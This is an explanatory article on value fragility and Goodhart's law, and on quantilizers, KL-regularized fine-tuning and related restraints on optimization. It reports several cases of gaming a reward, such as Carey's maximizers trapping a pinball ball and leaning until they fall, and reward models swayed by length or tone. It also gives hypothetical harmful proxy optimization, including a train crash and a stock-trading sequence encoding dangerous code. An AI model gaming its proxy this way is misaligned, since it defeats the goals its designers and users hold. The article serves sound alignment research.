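# Mild optimization, KL regularization and reward uncertainty as answers to the fragility of human value

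## Why a nearly right objective might not be good enough

Value fragility is the claim that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong version of human value will destroy most of that value. It comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the values people hold. Developers write down a goal or train a reward model (a network that learns from human judgements to score a system's outputs), and the system then works to raise the score, which is a proxy for human value. If U is the proxy's score for an outcome and V is the outcome's true value to people, the error is U minus V. For anything as complex as human welfare, that error will not be zero for every outcome.

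One response is to refine the proxy until it is exact. Mild optimization, KL regularization and reward uncertainty instead restrain a system whose proxy is still inexact, in the hope that an approximately right objective will then be good enough. Whether this can work depends on how a small error in the objective leads to a large loss.

### The claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the claim its name in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all of human value but lacked the dislike of repetition might find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that knew which feelings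 people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, might forever feel as if it had helped a friend without ever helping one. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, not that every omission would be.

His essay leaves open how hard the system has to optimize. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), takes the broader lesson to be that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) tends to lead to outcomes without value. He has also described value fragility in terms of two agents, A and B, where A need not be a machine. Their values differ slightly, even after each has thought them through. Value fragility is then the expectation that a future shaped very intensely by A's values will, by default, be worth little by B's values.

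Complexity of value is a separate claim from fragility, though people often confuse them. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky distinguishes three claims: what people want consists of many independent facts, no short rule generates those facts, and a specification that misses a few of them loses far more than a few percent of the value. Only the third is fragility. He illustrates it with an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. A system with 950 of the bytes might produce 0% of the value, not 95%, if the missing bytes were the ones that required somebody to be conscious.

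Complexity and fragility can occur separately. A phone number is simple but fragile, since one wrong digit reaches a stranger. A photograph is complex but robust, and a few wrong pixels do no harm. Complexity affects how hard it is to bring U close to V, and a language model trained on much of what people have written may bring it quite close (some researchers conclude that learned values need no restraint at all). Fragility affects how much harm the remaining error can do. If value is fragile, a system can understand people very well and still do terrible damage because of the part it has wrong.

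### How a proxy comes apart from its target

The usual explanation of the damage is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it. One involves interventions that break a causal link, and another involves other agents who game the measure. The two that matter here, regressional and extremal Goodhart, require only selection for a high score.

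Take a scout who picks basketball players by height alone. Height does help, so tall candidates are better on average, but skill depends on much else. When the scout selects for a high score he also selects for a large error, and the tallest candidate will probably be less good than his height suggests. This is regressional Goodhart. If V and the error are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances s² and σ², then the expected true value of a candidate who scores u is

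E[V | U = u] = u · s² / (s² + σ²).

With equal variances, half of any high score is error. The scout will be disappointed, but he should still take the tallest player, because expected V keeps rising with u. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to discount the score.

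If the scout now searches the whole world and all of history, he finds Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Wadlow grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. The relation between height and skill among ordinary people does not extend to him. This failure is called extremal Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line that fits a short stretch of a curve but diverges from it further out. Or the process itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can measure. In either case, the scout could not have foreseen the failure from a discount he learned from ordinary players.

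The conclusion that regressional Goodhart is benign also depends on assuming a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tails of the error distribution determine whether over-optimizing the proxy merely fails to help the true goal or harms it.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen. In this argument, the objective being optimized, U, and true value, V, are correlated within a narrow range of options. A stronger search covers a much larger space, where the correlation fails, so a maximal U is no evidence about V. The expected V is then that of a random arrangement of matter, which is roughly zero. He adds that the argument is not conclusive, since it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation fails.

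In the simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), researchers deploy an agent if its values differ from human values on no more than a set share of all possible states of the world. As the agent's power to optimize grows, probability concentrates on the states it rates highest. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if, in the limit, expected human value falls to that of the worst state, regardless of the starting point or the method of optimization. If people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, an agent's values can be catastrophic even if they differ from human values on only one state.

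Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7, 0.4 and 0 (both turn and collide). The agent agrees about the first three but rates the collision at 1.0, so when it optimizes fully, it crashes the trains every time.

The result is worse with continuous states, because however strict the test is, some catastrophic proxy passes it. Roughly, such a proxy copies the human value function but adds a spike at its lowest point, so thin that the test almost never lands on it. Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can go wrong if it trades those things off at different rates than people do. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction completely for more meals.

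These results show only that bad proxies can exist, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They concede that the spiked function is not a natural one, and they expect most natural proxies to be fine under a strict test. They do not have the probability distribution over proxies that they would need to say how often training would produce a bad one.

Suppose instead that the proxy U differs from the true value V by at most ε for every outcome. If option x maximizes U, then V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε. U(x) is at least the proxy score of the truly best option, which is at least that option's true value minus ε. So the system loses at most 2ε of true value, however hard it optimizes. The trouble comes from rare, large errors, which a test that samples ordinary cases is bad at finding.

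### Grace's doubt and Turner's reply

Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), doubts that the usual examples of errors in specifying human value are representative. In them, a person writes out human value by hand and forgets a whole component, such as consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces does not make this sort of mistake, and its imperfect faces are mostly still very face-like. Grace expects learned values to be somewhat off, but much closer to the real ones in the respect that counts than those examples suggest.

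The weak point in her comparison is that producing a typical face is a different task from searching all possible images for the one that a face-recognizer scores highest. That search can turn up images that no person would call a face. Learning reduces the error on typical cases, where the proxy was already doing well.

Grace also thinks the argument assumes a sudden takeover by a system whose values then stay fixed. If AI instead becomes a large part of the world gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on how fast they do so compared with how fast its influence grows. Law and social pressure already correct companies and political processes that diverge from broad human values, and she finds it far from obvious that imperfect AI would be worse. This seems right, but it makes the safety of a flawed objective depend on people remaining able to intervene.

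Carlsmith raises a different difficulty. Some of his friends would accept endless repeated bliss, or happy lives inside a simulation, and by the standard of *Value is Fragile* those friends would ruin the future. Taken without limits, the argument implies that almost everyone would ruin the future by almost everyone else's standards. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do far better than that. If he is right, some differences in values survive strong optimization, and we can't tell which ones from the general argument.

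The AI researcher Alex Turner, reviewing Grace's essay and the discussion under it, argued that the two sides were debating an incomplete question. Fragility measures how much the value of an outcome changes when somebody perturbs the goals of the actors who shape it. That depends on the perturbation and on the dynamics, meaning everything that happens between the flawed goal and the result. A maximizer and a mild optimizer given the same flawed picture of human value will produce different outcomes. Someone who imagines a maximizer taking over quickly will call value fragile, while someone who imagines many semi-aligned systems being corrected will deny it, even though the two may agree about human value.

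John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that he would leave the dynamics out and ask which errors count as small, since "slightly wrong" has no meaning without a measure of distance. The railway example supports him, because the agent's error is small only if we count settings and ignore what is at stake in each. However, a better measure does not remove the problem. When Cross and colleagues let the test concentrate entirely on the worst state, fully catastrophic proxies can disappear, but proxies arbitrarily close to catastrophic remain.

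If Turner is right that the loss depends on the optimization process as well as on the size of the error in the objective, developers can try to reduce the loss by restraining that process.

- **Limited optimization** has the system stop short of the highest-scoring option. The standard design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016: it ranks options by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, giving each option the weight it has in some trusted pattern of behaviour.
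- **Anchoring** keeps the system close to that trusted pattern, the reference policy, which might be a model of how people act or write. In KL regularization, developers subtract from the proxy score a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and a coefficient called beta sets the size of the penalty.
- **Reward uncertainty** means that the system holds a probability distribution over many possible reward functions instead of one fixed function. It then has a reason to avoid actions that some of the candidates rate as terrible, and to let people correct it.

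### Measuring optimization pressure

"Optimizing hard" needs a number if anyone is to limit it. The usual choice is the distance between what the system does and what the reference policy would have done, as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures it. If the reference policy chooses option x with probability π₀(x) and the system chooses it with probability π(x), then

KL = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

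The unit is the nat. A system that copies the reference policy scores zero.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only from the top 1% of options and makes each a hundred times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is therefore ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n, a common way to get better answers from a language model, draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If all possible answers are ranked from 0 to 1 by score, the best of n draws has rank r with density n·rⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density, which is the KL divergence from the reference policy, is ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 100 this is 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Best-of-100 departs less from the reference policy than a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%, because in about 37% of cases (0.99 to the power 100) none of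 the hundred draws lands in the top 1%.

Both figures assume that no single answer takes up much of the reference policy's probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the best-of-n formula as an upper bound. In the numerical examples of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the divergence levels off. It has to, because once a system always gives the top answer, it can diverge no further. Its divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability the reference policy gives that answer.

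The scale is logarithmic, so each additional nat takes more draws than the last. Going from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 takes a hundred times as many draws and adds 4.6 nats.

The railway junction shows what happens when a flawed proxy is optimized harder. Suppose that human signallers are the reference policy, and that they choose the setting that leads to a collision once in a thousand times and the other three settings equally often. (These frequencies are invented.) The system multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(kU) and rescales. This is one of the optimizers that Cross and colleagues describe, and k is its power.

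| Power k | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy score U | Expected true value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Over the first nat, the system is a clear improvement on the signallers. By 2.3 nats it is worse than they were, but someone who watched only its proxy score, in the U column, would see steady improvement even as a collision became nearly certain. With different frequencies the turning point would come earlier or later, so a developer can't tell where to stop from the number of nats alone.

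### Two meanings of "acceptable"

Whether a restraint makes a nearly right objective good enough depends on the standard. The lower standard is avoiding catastrophe, so that people stay alive and in charge. The higher standard is securing most of the value that was attainable. A restraint may well meet only the lower standard. For example, a system that stays close to what people would have done will mostly get the sort of results that people get, which may fall well short of what was attainable.

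How much this matters depends on how much value lies between the two standards. Grace suspects that a somewhat misaligned AI might still produce a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, argues instead that the future could fall far short of what was possible even with abundance for all and no obvious catastrophe, because a single flaw that is easy to introduce could eliminate most of the value. For example, if total value is the product of ten factors, a world that does 80% as well as possible on each achieves only about 11% of the possible total.

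Forethought reckons that, on that view, a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction would be preferable to many guaranteed futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms but far short of the best. Somebody who would take that gamble will see little point in a restraint that only prevents disaster. Most people would refuse it, and preventing disaster is most of what they want from a restraint.

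A restraint could also help meet the higher standard indirectly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people aimed at flight. People can reach a narrow target if they keep aiming at it, so a restrained system that leaves them able to do that would not have to reach the target itself.

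## Limiting how hard a system optimizes

In Yudkowsky's account of mild optimization, a capable machine told to paint one car pink should paint the car and then stop, without continuing to pursue tiny increases in its score.

It is hard to write down a rule that produces this behaviour, and capping the reward is not enough. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The machine is never quite certain that it has succeeded, and it ranks a plan with a 99.99% chance of success above one with a 99.9% chance. It can keep raising that chance by adding another coat, posting a guard, or painting a few billion spare cars. As long as using more energy slightly raises the probability of success, a system that maximizes this function will use all the energy it can reach.

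A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold, say 0.95, instead of looking for the highest score. Yudkowsky grants that this rule allows mild behaviour, but it doesn't require it. The plan with billions of spare cars also passes the threshold, and so does a plan to build a maximizer and hand it the job. Stuart Armstrong drew the same conclusion in his 2011 LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. The threshold removes only plans that score too low, so it doesn't address extremal Goodhart, which concerns the plans that score highest.

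Telling the system to keep its side effects small doesn't solve this problem either. A system that minimizes its impact as hard as it can is still a maximizer, and it will find any flaws in the measure of impact. Yudkowsky therefore wants mildness alongside such safeguards, since a system that optimizes an imperfect measure only mildly is less likely to exploit its flaws.

### Choosing at random from the best options

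Taylor's quantilizer limits the probabilities of actions instead of their scores. It ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by probability under the reference policy, not by number of actions. It imitates the reference policy at q = 1 and approaches maximization as q approaches 0, though only over actions with nonzero probability under the reference policy.

*New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the work Taylor did there, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. In one of its examples, developers tell a system to cure cancer. A plan that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease might get an excellent proxy score. But people trying to cure cancer hardly ever choose such a plan, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour will seldom choose it either.

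A short calculation shows how seldom. Let c(x) be the harm in option x that the proxy leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, but it must never be negative. The quantilizer gives an option in the top fraction the probability π₀(x)/q, and gives the rest zero (an option on the boundary gets something in between). So for every option,

π(x) ≤ π₀(x) / q.

Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all the options gives

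Σ π(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(x)·c(x).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. If the reference policy is people's usual behavior, and it causes a particular disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000.

Whether that is good enough depends on how often the reference policy goes wrong. The signallers at the railway junction caused a collision one time in a thousand, and the flawed proxy gave the collision its top score. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer causes a collision one time in a hundred, and its expected true value is 0.89, compared with the signallers' 0.67. With q = 0.01, it causes a collision one time in ten, and the expected value falls to 0.81. With q = 0.001, it causes one every time. The harm reaches the bound exactly in each case because the proxy ranks the worst option highest.

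Taylor also proved that no other policy can achieve a higher expected proxy score under the same guarantee. Suppose the developers require expected harm to be at most 1/q times the reference policy's, whichever options turn out to be harmful. Then no option can have more than 1/q times its reference probability, because the guarantee would fail if all the harm lay in that option. Under this cap, a policy maximizes its expected proxy score by giving the highest-scoring option as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which makes it a quantilizer.

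This optimality result assumes that developers know almost nothing about where the harm lies. If they knew that certain high-scoring options were harmless, they could do better by choosing those more often. Almost any way of restraining a policy is also optimal for some worst-case problem. A KL penalty, for example, is optimal against a different set of possible errors. The theorem therefore favours quantilizers only if their worst case is the one to worry about. That worst case does seem to fit extremal Goodhart rather well, since there the errors are rare in ordinary behaviour, can be of any size, and occur in places that nobody has identified.

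The cap applies to good options as well as bad ones. If the people in the reference distribution would find a cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in ten million. Yudkowsky raises a version of this worry, that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes where they are very improbable as things stand. Taylor's bound therefore helps much more with the lower of the two standards, avoiding catastrophe, than with the higher.

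### When ordinary behaviour is a bad guide

MIRI also mentions a problem with reference policies whose ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, someone who leaves for work five minutes late may prevent a road accident or cause one. The person has no idea which, and across many mornings the good and the harm roughly cancel out. A system that could predict such effects would assign very high or very low expected utility to many ordinary actions. The expected harm of ordinary behaviour would then be enormous, so a bound of 1/q times that harm would offer little protection. The quantilizer might multiply the harm without keeping the benefit that used to balance it.

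Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what this does to the guarantee. Carey writes true value as the proxy score plus an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer wants but left out. The demonstrations are adequate if this implicit reward averages at least −k over what the demonstrators do. If the proxy never underrates an option by more than c, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

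E[U] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q,

where E[U] is its expected proxy score. The last term is the price of hidden benefits. With q = 0.1, every unit by which the proxy might underrate an ordinary option takes nine units off the guarantee, because unseen benefits in most of the demonstrations may be masking unseen harm in a few of them.

If the proxy might underrate options by any amount, the guarantee disappears. Carey shows that imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee, unless there is a limit on how much the proxy can overrate an option. With such a limit, imitation and outright maximization both have guarantees, and a quantilizer's guarantee is worse than the better of the two. So the argument for quantilizers is strong when the proxy leaves out harms and weak when it leaves out benefits. Most of the catastrophes people fear from AI are harms of the kind a proxy leaves out, which is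 some reason to think the first case is the important one.

### Many small choices

Taylor's guarantee covers a single decision. If a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance per decision and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. Under the reference policy, with a chance of one in a million per decision, it would be about 1%.

Harm that comes from a combination of choices grows much faster. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes 20 decisions in a row, each option becomes at most twice as likely as under the reference policy, but a particular sequence of 20 options can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If the reference policy makes each decision by tossing a coin between two options, it produces that sequence about once in a million runs, while the quantilizer can produce it every time. In the units used earlier, each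 decision adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, for a total of nearly 14.

Taylor gives the example of a stock-trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, with a reference policy that chooses by coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI, and a rule that examines one trade at a time can't detect this, because each trade is ordinary and only the full sequence is unusual.

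The remedy is to quantilize over whole plans, so that the cap applies to the entire sequence. This lowers performance a lot. Suppose each of the 20 decisions is to pick a number between 0 and 1, which is also its score, and the reference policy picks uniformly at random. The reference policy's total score averages 10. A system that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.5 picks from the upper half every time and averages 15. A system that picks from the best half of all 20-step plans averages only about 11, because most plans, even fairly good ones, mix high and low numbers. The average gain per step over the reference policy shrinks as plans get longer.

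Quantilizing each step separately still keeps the total harm within 1/q times the reference policy's total if that harm is just the sum of the harms of the separate steps. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy used an assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to systems that act over many steps in a changing environment. Taylor's intuition was that choosing separately is usually not dangerous, but she left open whether some condition on the harm would permit it in ordinary cases and still rule it out for the stock trader. Critics doubt that the additive assumption holds for a capable system that plans ahead, since planning consists of choosing steps for their combined effect.

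### Letting knowledge of value set q

In a second argument, Taylor relates the choice of q to the quality of the proxy. Suppose the developers know that the proxy's absolute error averages at most k over the reference policy's actions. By the same bound, it averages at most k/q over the quantilizer's actions, so the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.

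This gives a best value for q. Suppose the reference policy's options have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true value is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q = √(2k). If the average error k is 0.02, the best q is 0.2, and the guarantee is 0.80. If the developers improve the proxy until k is 0.0002, they can safely lower q to 0.02, and the guarantee rises to 0.98. With the worse proxy, the guarantee at q = 0.02 would have been slightly below zero.

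Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, generalized this argument in 2023. Instead of a single proxy score, his system has a probability distribution over what the true value of each plan might be. Write φ(v | x) for the density it gives to plan x having true value v. The argument starts from a generalization bound, which is a limit on how badly a learned model does on new cases of the same kind as its training cases:

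average over x from π₀ of [ −ln φ(V(x) | x) ] ≤ B.

The quantity in brackets is large when the system assigned a low probability to a plan's true value. Developers could estimate the average by having people judge plans kept out of training, then add a margin for sampling error to get B.

The second step is to consider every policy that reweights the reference policy without making any plan more than 1/q times as likely. Taylor's inequality holds for all of these policies, not only for quantilizers, and for any quantity that is never negative. Gillen applies it to the system's own error. He adds a constant C to the bracketed quantity to keep it from going below zero, and finds that under the new policy the average error plus C is at most (B + C)/q. So the harder the system optimizes, the more wrong it may be about the value of the plans it chooses, up to this bound on the average error.

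Finally, Gillen treats every value function that satisfies this limit as possibly the true one, and looks for the policy with the highest expected value under the worst of them. A low q favours plans with high estimated value, but it also allows more candidate value functions, including worse ones. The best policy balances these two effects, so B determines how hard the system should optimize. The better the system knows the true value function, the smaller B is and the harder it can optimize, so it optimizes less in unfamiliar situations, where its knowledge is poor.

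The best policy is often a quantilizer, and always is when the known limit is on the average distance between proxy and true value. With Gillen's logarithmic measure of error, the best policy can also drop the very highest-ranked plans if their estimates are too noisy to trust.

The derivation asks a good deal of the reference distribution:

- People must be able to judge the outcomes of plans drawn from it. If the judges all make the same mistake, a test against their judgements will not reveal it.
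- The plans it proposes in use must be of the same kind as the ones on which developers measured B.
- Useful plans must be fairly common in it. Under a uniform distribution over all possible plans, almost everything is useless, so q would have to be minute and the knowledge of value nearly perfect.
- It needs some spread. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, and then the top 1% of the distribution contains the same action as the rest.

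There are also practical difficulties. Known bounds for neural networks are loose. Gillen cites one that guarantees at most about 16% error for a handwritten-digit classifier whose real error is probably 1.8%. A loose bound is safe but forces the system to optimize less than it could. He had no fast method for computing the right weights in a language model, and he admits that developers will be tempted to loosen q. For plans with many steps, he suggests choosing each step conditional on the earlier ones, so the whole plan keeps the probability the theory gives it. This would solve the stock trader problem if the system can compute those conditional probabilities accurately.

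Later in 2023, Gillen and several collaborators concluded that a system with correct beliefs about its proxy's errors would do best to discount the proxy for the errors it expects and then maximize. Mild optimization is for systems whose beliefs about those errors are also somewhat wrong. A maximizer with such beliefs will tend to choose the options for which the discount is too small, so Goodhart's law applies to the discounted proxy too. In that case, a cap on optimization that does not depend on the discount being right is worth some loss of performance.

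### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey built quantilizers for three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a system can game. Human players provided demonstrations consisting of 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper (a one-legged robot) and 380 games of Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by total proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them. Because Carey ranked whole runs, the selection did not compound from step to step. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the runs and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

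| Task | Proxy | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
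| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks, even in the two where they had no theoretical guarantee. But plain imitation also beat the maximizer, and a quantilizer is worth building only if it improves on imitation. The quantilizers clearly did so only in Hopper, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong. They did rather poorly in Video Pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied. It applied there because trapping the ball could only subtract from the true score.

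A lack of data may be part of the reason. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 of 3,835 runs to learn from, and about four of 380 games. Carey points out that the theory describes an exact quantilizer, but the experiments used networks that only approximated one from samples. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper were also tiny, with two layers of 20 nodes. The results show that selecting good demonstrations can help when the proxy correlates with skill among human players, as forward lean did in Hopper, but they are weak evidence about systems that can find strategies no person would think of.

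### A quantilizer for language models

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is too pessimistic for a language model giving a single answer, because the model already supplies a reference policy. Developers can draw as many samples from it as they can pay for and rank them with a reward model.

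Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at a quantilizer by this route, though they do not use the name. Their starting point is a defect of best-of-n: with more draws, it becomes more likely that the winner is an answer that the reward model overrates. They add a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and look for the policy that maximizes

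E[U] − R · (average over π₀ of the excess of π(x)/π₀(x) above M),

where R is the highest possible reward. Making an answer up to M times as likely costs nothing, and only the excess counts. They prove that the best policy is to sample from the reference policy's answers among the top 1/M by proxy score. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

The procedure draws N answers, ranks them with the reward model, and returns one at random from the best N/M. With 1,000 draws and M = 10, it chooses at random from the best hundred. M sets the optimization pressure, whereas in best-of-n the number of draws does. Extra computing therefore does no harm, because more draws only locate the top tenth more precisely.

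Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the system's answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference policy. They measure the proxy's quality by its pairwise error, the share of pairs of reference answers that it ranks in the wrong order. Because no answer becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, Taylor's bound applies with misranking as the harm, and the win rate computed from the proxy can be wrong by at most M times the pairwise error.

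Suppose a reward model misranks one pair in a thousand. The win rate would be 1 − 1/(2M) with a perfect proxy, and the guaranteed win rate is that figure minus an error term of 0.001 × M. At M = 10, the guarantee is about 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. At M = 500, it is about 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, no better than the 0.5 that the reference policy scores against itself. The best guarantee, about 0.955, comes at M = 22. These figures leave out a small term, at most 1/N, for the limited number of draws. They are also worst cases, so a system with M = 500 might do very well, but its developers could not infer that from the pairwise error.

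A less accurate reward model leaves little room for optimization pressure. If the pairwise error is ε, the best guaranteed win rate is 1 − √(2ε), which falls to 0.5 when the reward model misranks one pair in eight. At higher error rates, the formula does not guarantee that selecting by the proxy improves on the reference policy.

A policy with a high win rate can also cause a disaster, because win rate measures how often its answers lose but not how badly. A policy that wins 94% of comparisons might lose the rest by a little or by a catastrophic margin, and Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a small loss in expected true reward. They consider win rate the more natural measure for chat and creative writing, where people only compare answers and nobody observes a numerical true reward. They are probably right about those uses, but fragility of value concerns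 rare, very large losses. For these, the relevant limit is Taylor's original one, under which expected harm can be up to M times what the reference policy causes.

Developers may not want the method. Sriraman and Block show that ordinary best-of-n, with n chosen well, already achieves nearly the best possible win rate, and they expect it to remain the usual choice where extra draws are not a concern. Their guarantee also covers only one answer to one prompt. An agent that takes hundreds of actions to finish a job faces the problem of the 20 decisions again, so it would need a limit on the whole job.

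### Aiming at a target

Quantilizers still rank options by a score and prefer those at the top. Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators think the problem starts with the assumption that maximizing some objective function would make a powerful system behave well. They have worked on designs that give the system an aspiration instead of an objective to maximize. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (dated October 2023 on LessWrong), Clément Dumas and Heitzig study agents that receive a target for their expected return and try to meet it exactly.

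Suppose the target is 10, and the agent can choose between an action with an expected return of 4 and another with an expected return of 12. It takes the second action three times out of four, since 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. Overshooting counts as a failure just as much as falling short, so the agent has no reason to look for an action worth 1,000.

Aiming for a target average removes the incentive to seek extreme scores, which a satisficer's threshold does not do, but it restricts very little else. The agent could still take an action worth 1,000 if it did so rarely enough to keep the average at 10. There are also usually many ways to reach a moderate target, some of them harmful. An aspiration-based agent needs further criteria to choose among them, and those criteria would be subject to Goodhart's law too if the agent optimized them as hard as it could.

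## Keeping behaviour close to a human-like prior

An aspiration-based agent needs another criterion for choosing among the ways to reach its target, and an obvious candidate is how likely a person would be to act in each way. A clerk facing an angry customer might pay the refund, refuse it or fetch a manager. He would almost never delete the customer's account to end the complaint, even though no one has told him not to.

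A language model that learns to predict human text picks up much of what people value, in a form nobody could have written down, because what people warn against, apologize for and take for granted shows in what they write. Further training can damage what the model has learned, which is the case for anchoring it to its earlier behaviour. But people also write lies and abuse, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists offensive, biased and dishonest output among the things language models reproduce from their training data. Developers therefore want to change the model, and they use a reward model to steer the change.

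Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual training sequence. Developers take a model that predicts text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then show people pairs of answers and train a reward model on which answer each person prefers. Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model. The reference policy is usually the fine-tuned model from before this last step.

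The reward model has mostly seen answers of the kind the reference policy gives, so its scores are most reliable there. Further away, extremal Goodhart sets in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can come to dominate the score. Anchoring the model to the reference policy is meant to keep it where the scores are reliable.

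### The penalty and its optimum

In KL regularization, developers look for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

the expected proxy score minus beta times the divergence from the reference policy π₀. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. For any policy π, it equals β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The term β·ln Z is the same for every policy, and the divergence from π* is zero only for π* itself.

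This is the optimizer from the railway junction, with power k equal to 1/β. There, the system did worse than the human signallers at k = 50, or β = 0.02. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, which ran from 0 to 1 at the junction. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so it doesn't matter that comparisons between answers reveal only differences in score. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero.

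Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores that answer 10 points higher than the others, which all get the same score. With beta at 1, the answer's weight relative to the others rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it gets about 2% of the probability. With beta at 0.5, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and it gets about 99.8%. Halving beta raises the divergence from the reference policy from 0.2 nats to 13.8.

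In this example, then, halving beta can turn a model that has hardly changed into one that gives the same answer nearly every time. The probability of that answer passes one half when beta falls to 0.72. To predict this threshold, a developer would need to know that the answer exists, how rare it is and how far its score exceeds the others.

### Reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability multiplied by the strength of the evidence gives a posterior probability. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an actual case of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, e^(U/β) as the evidence from the reward, and training as a way of approximating the posterior.

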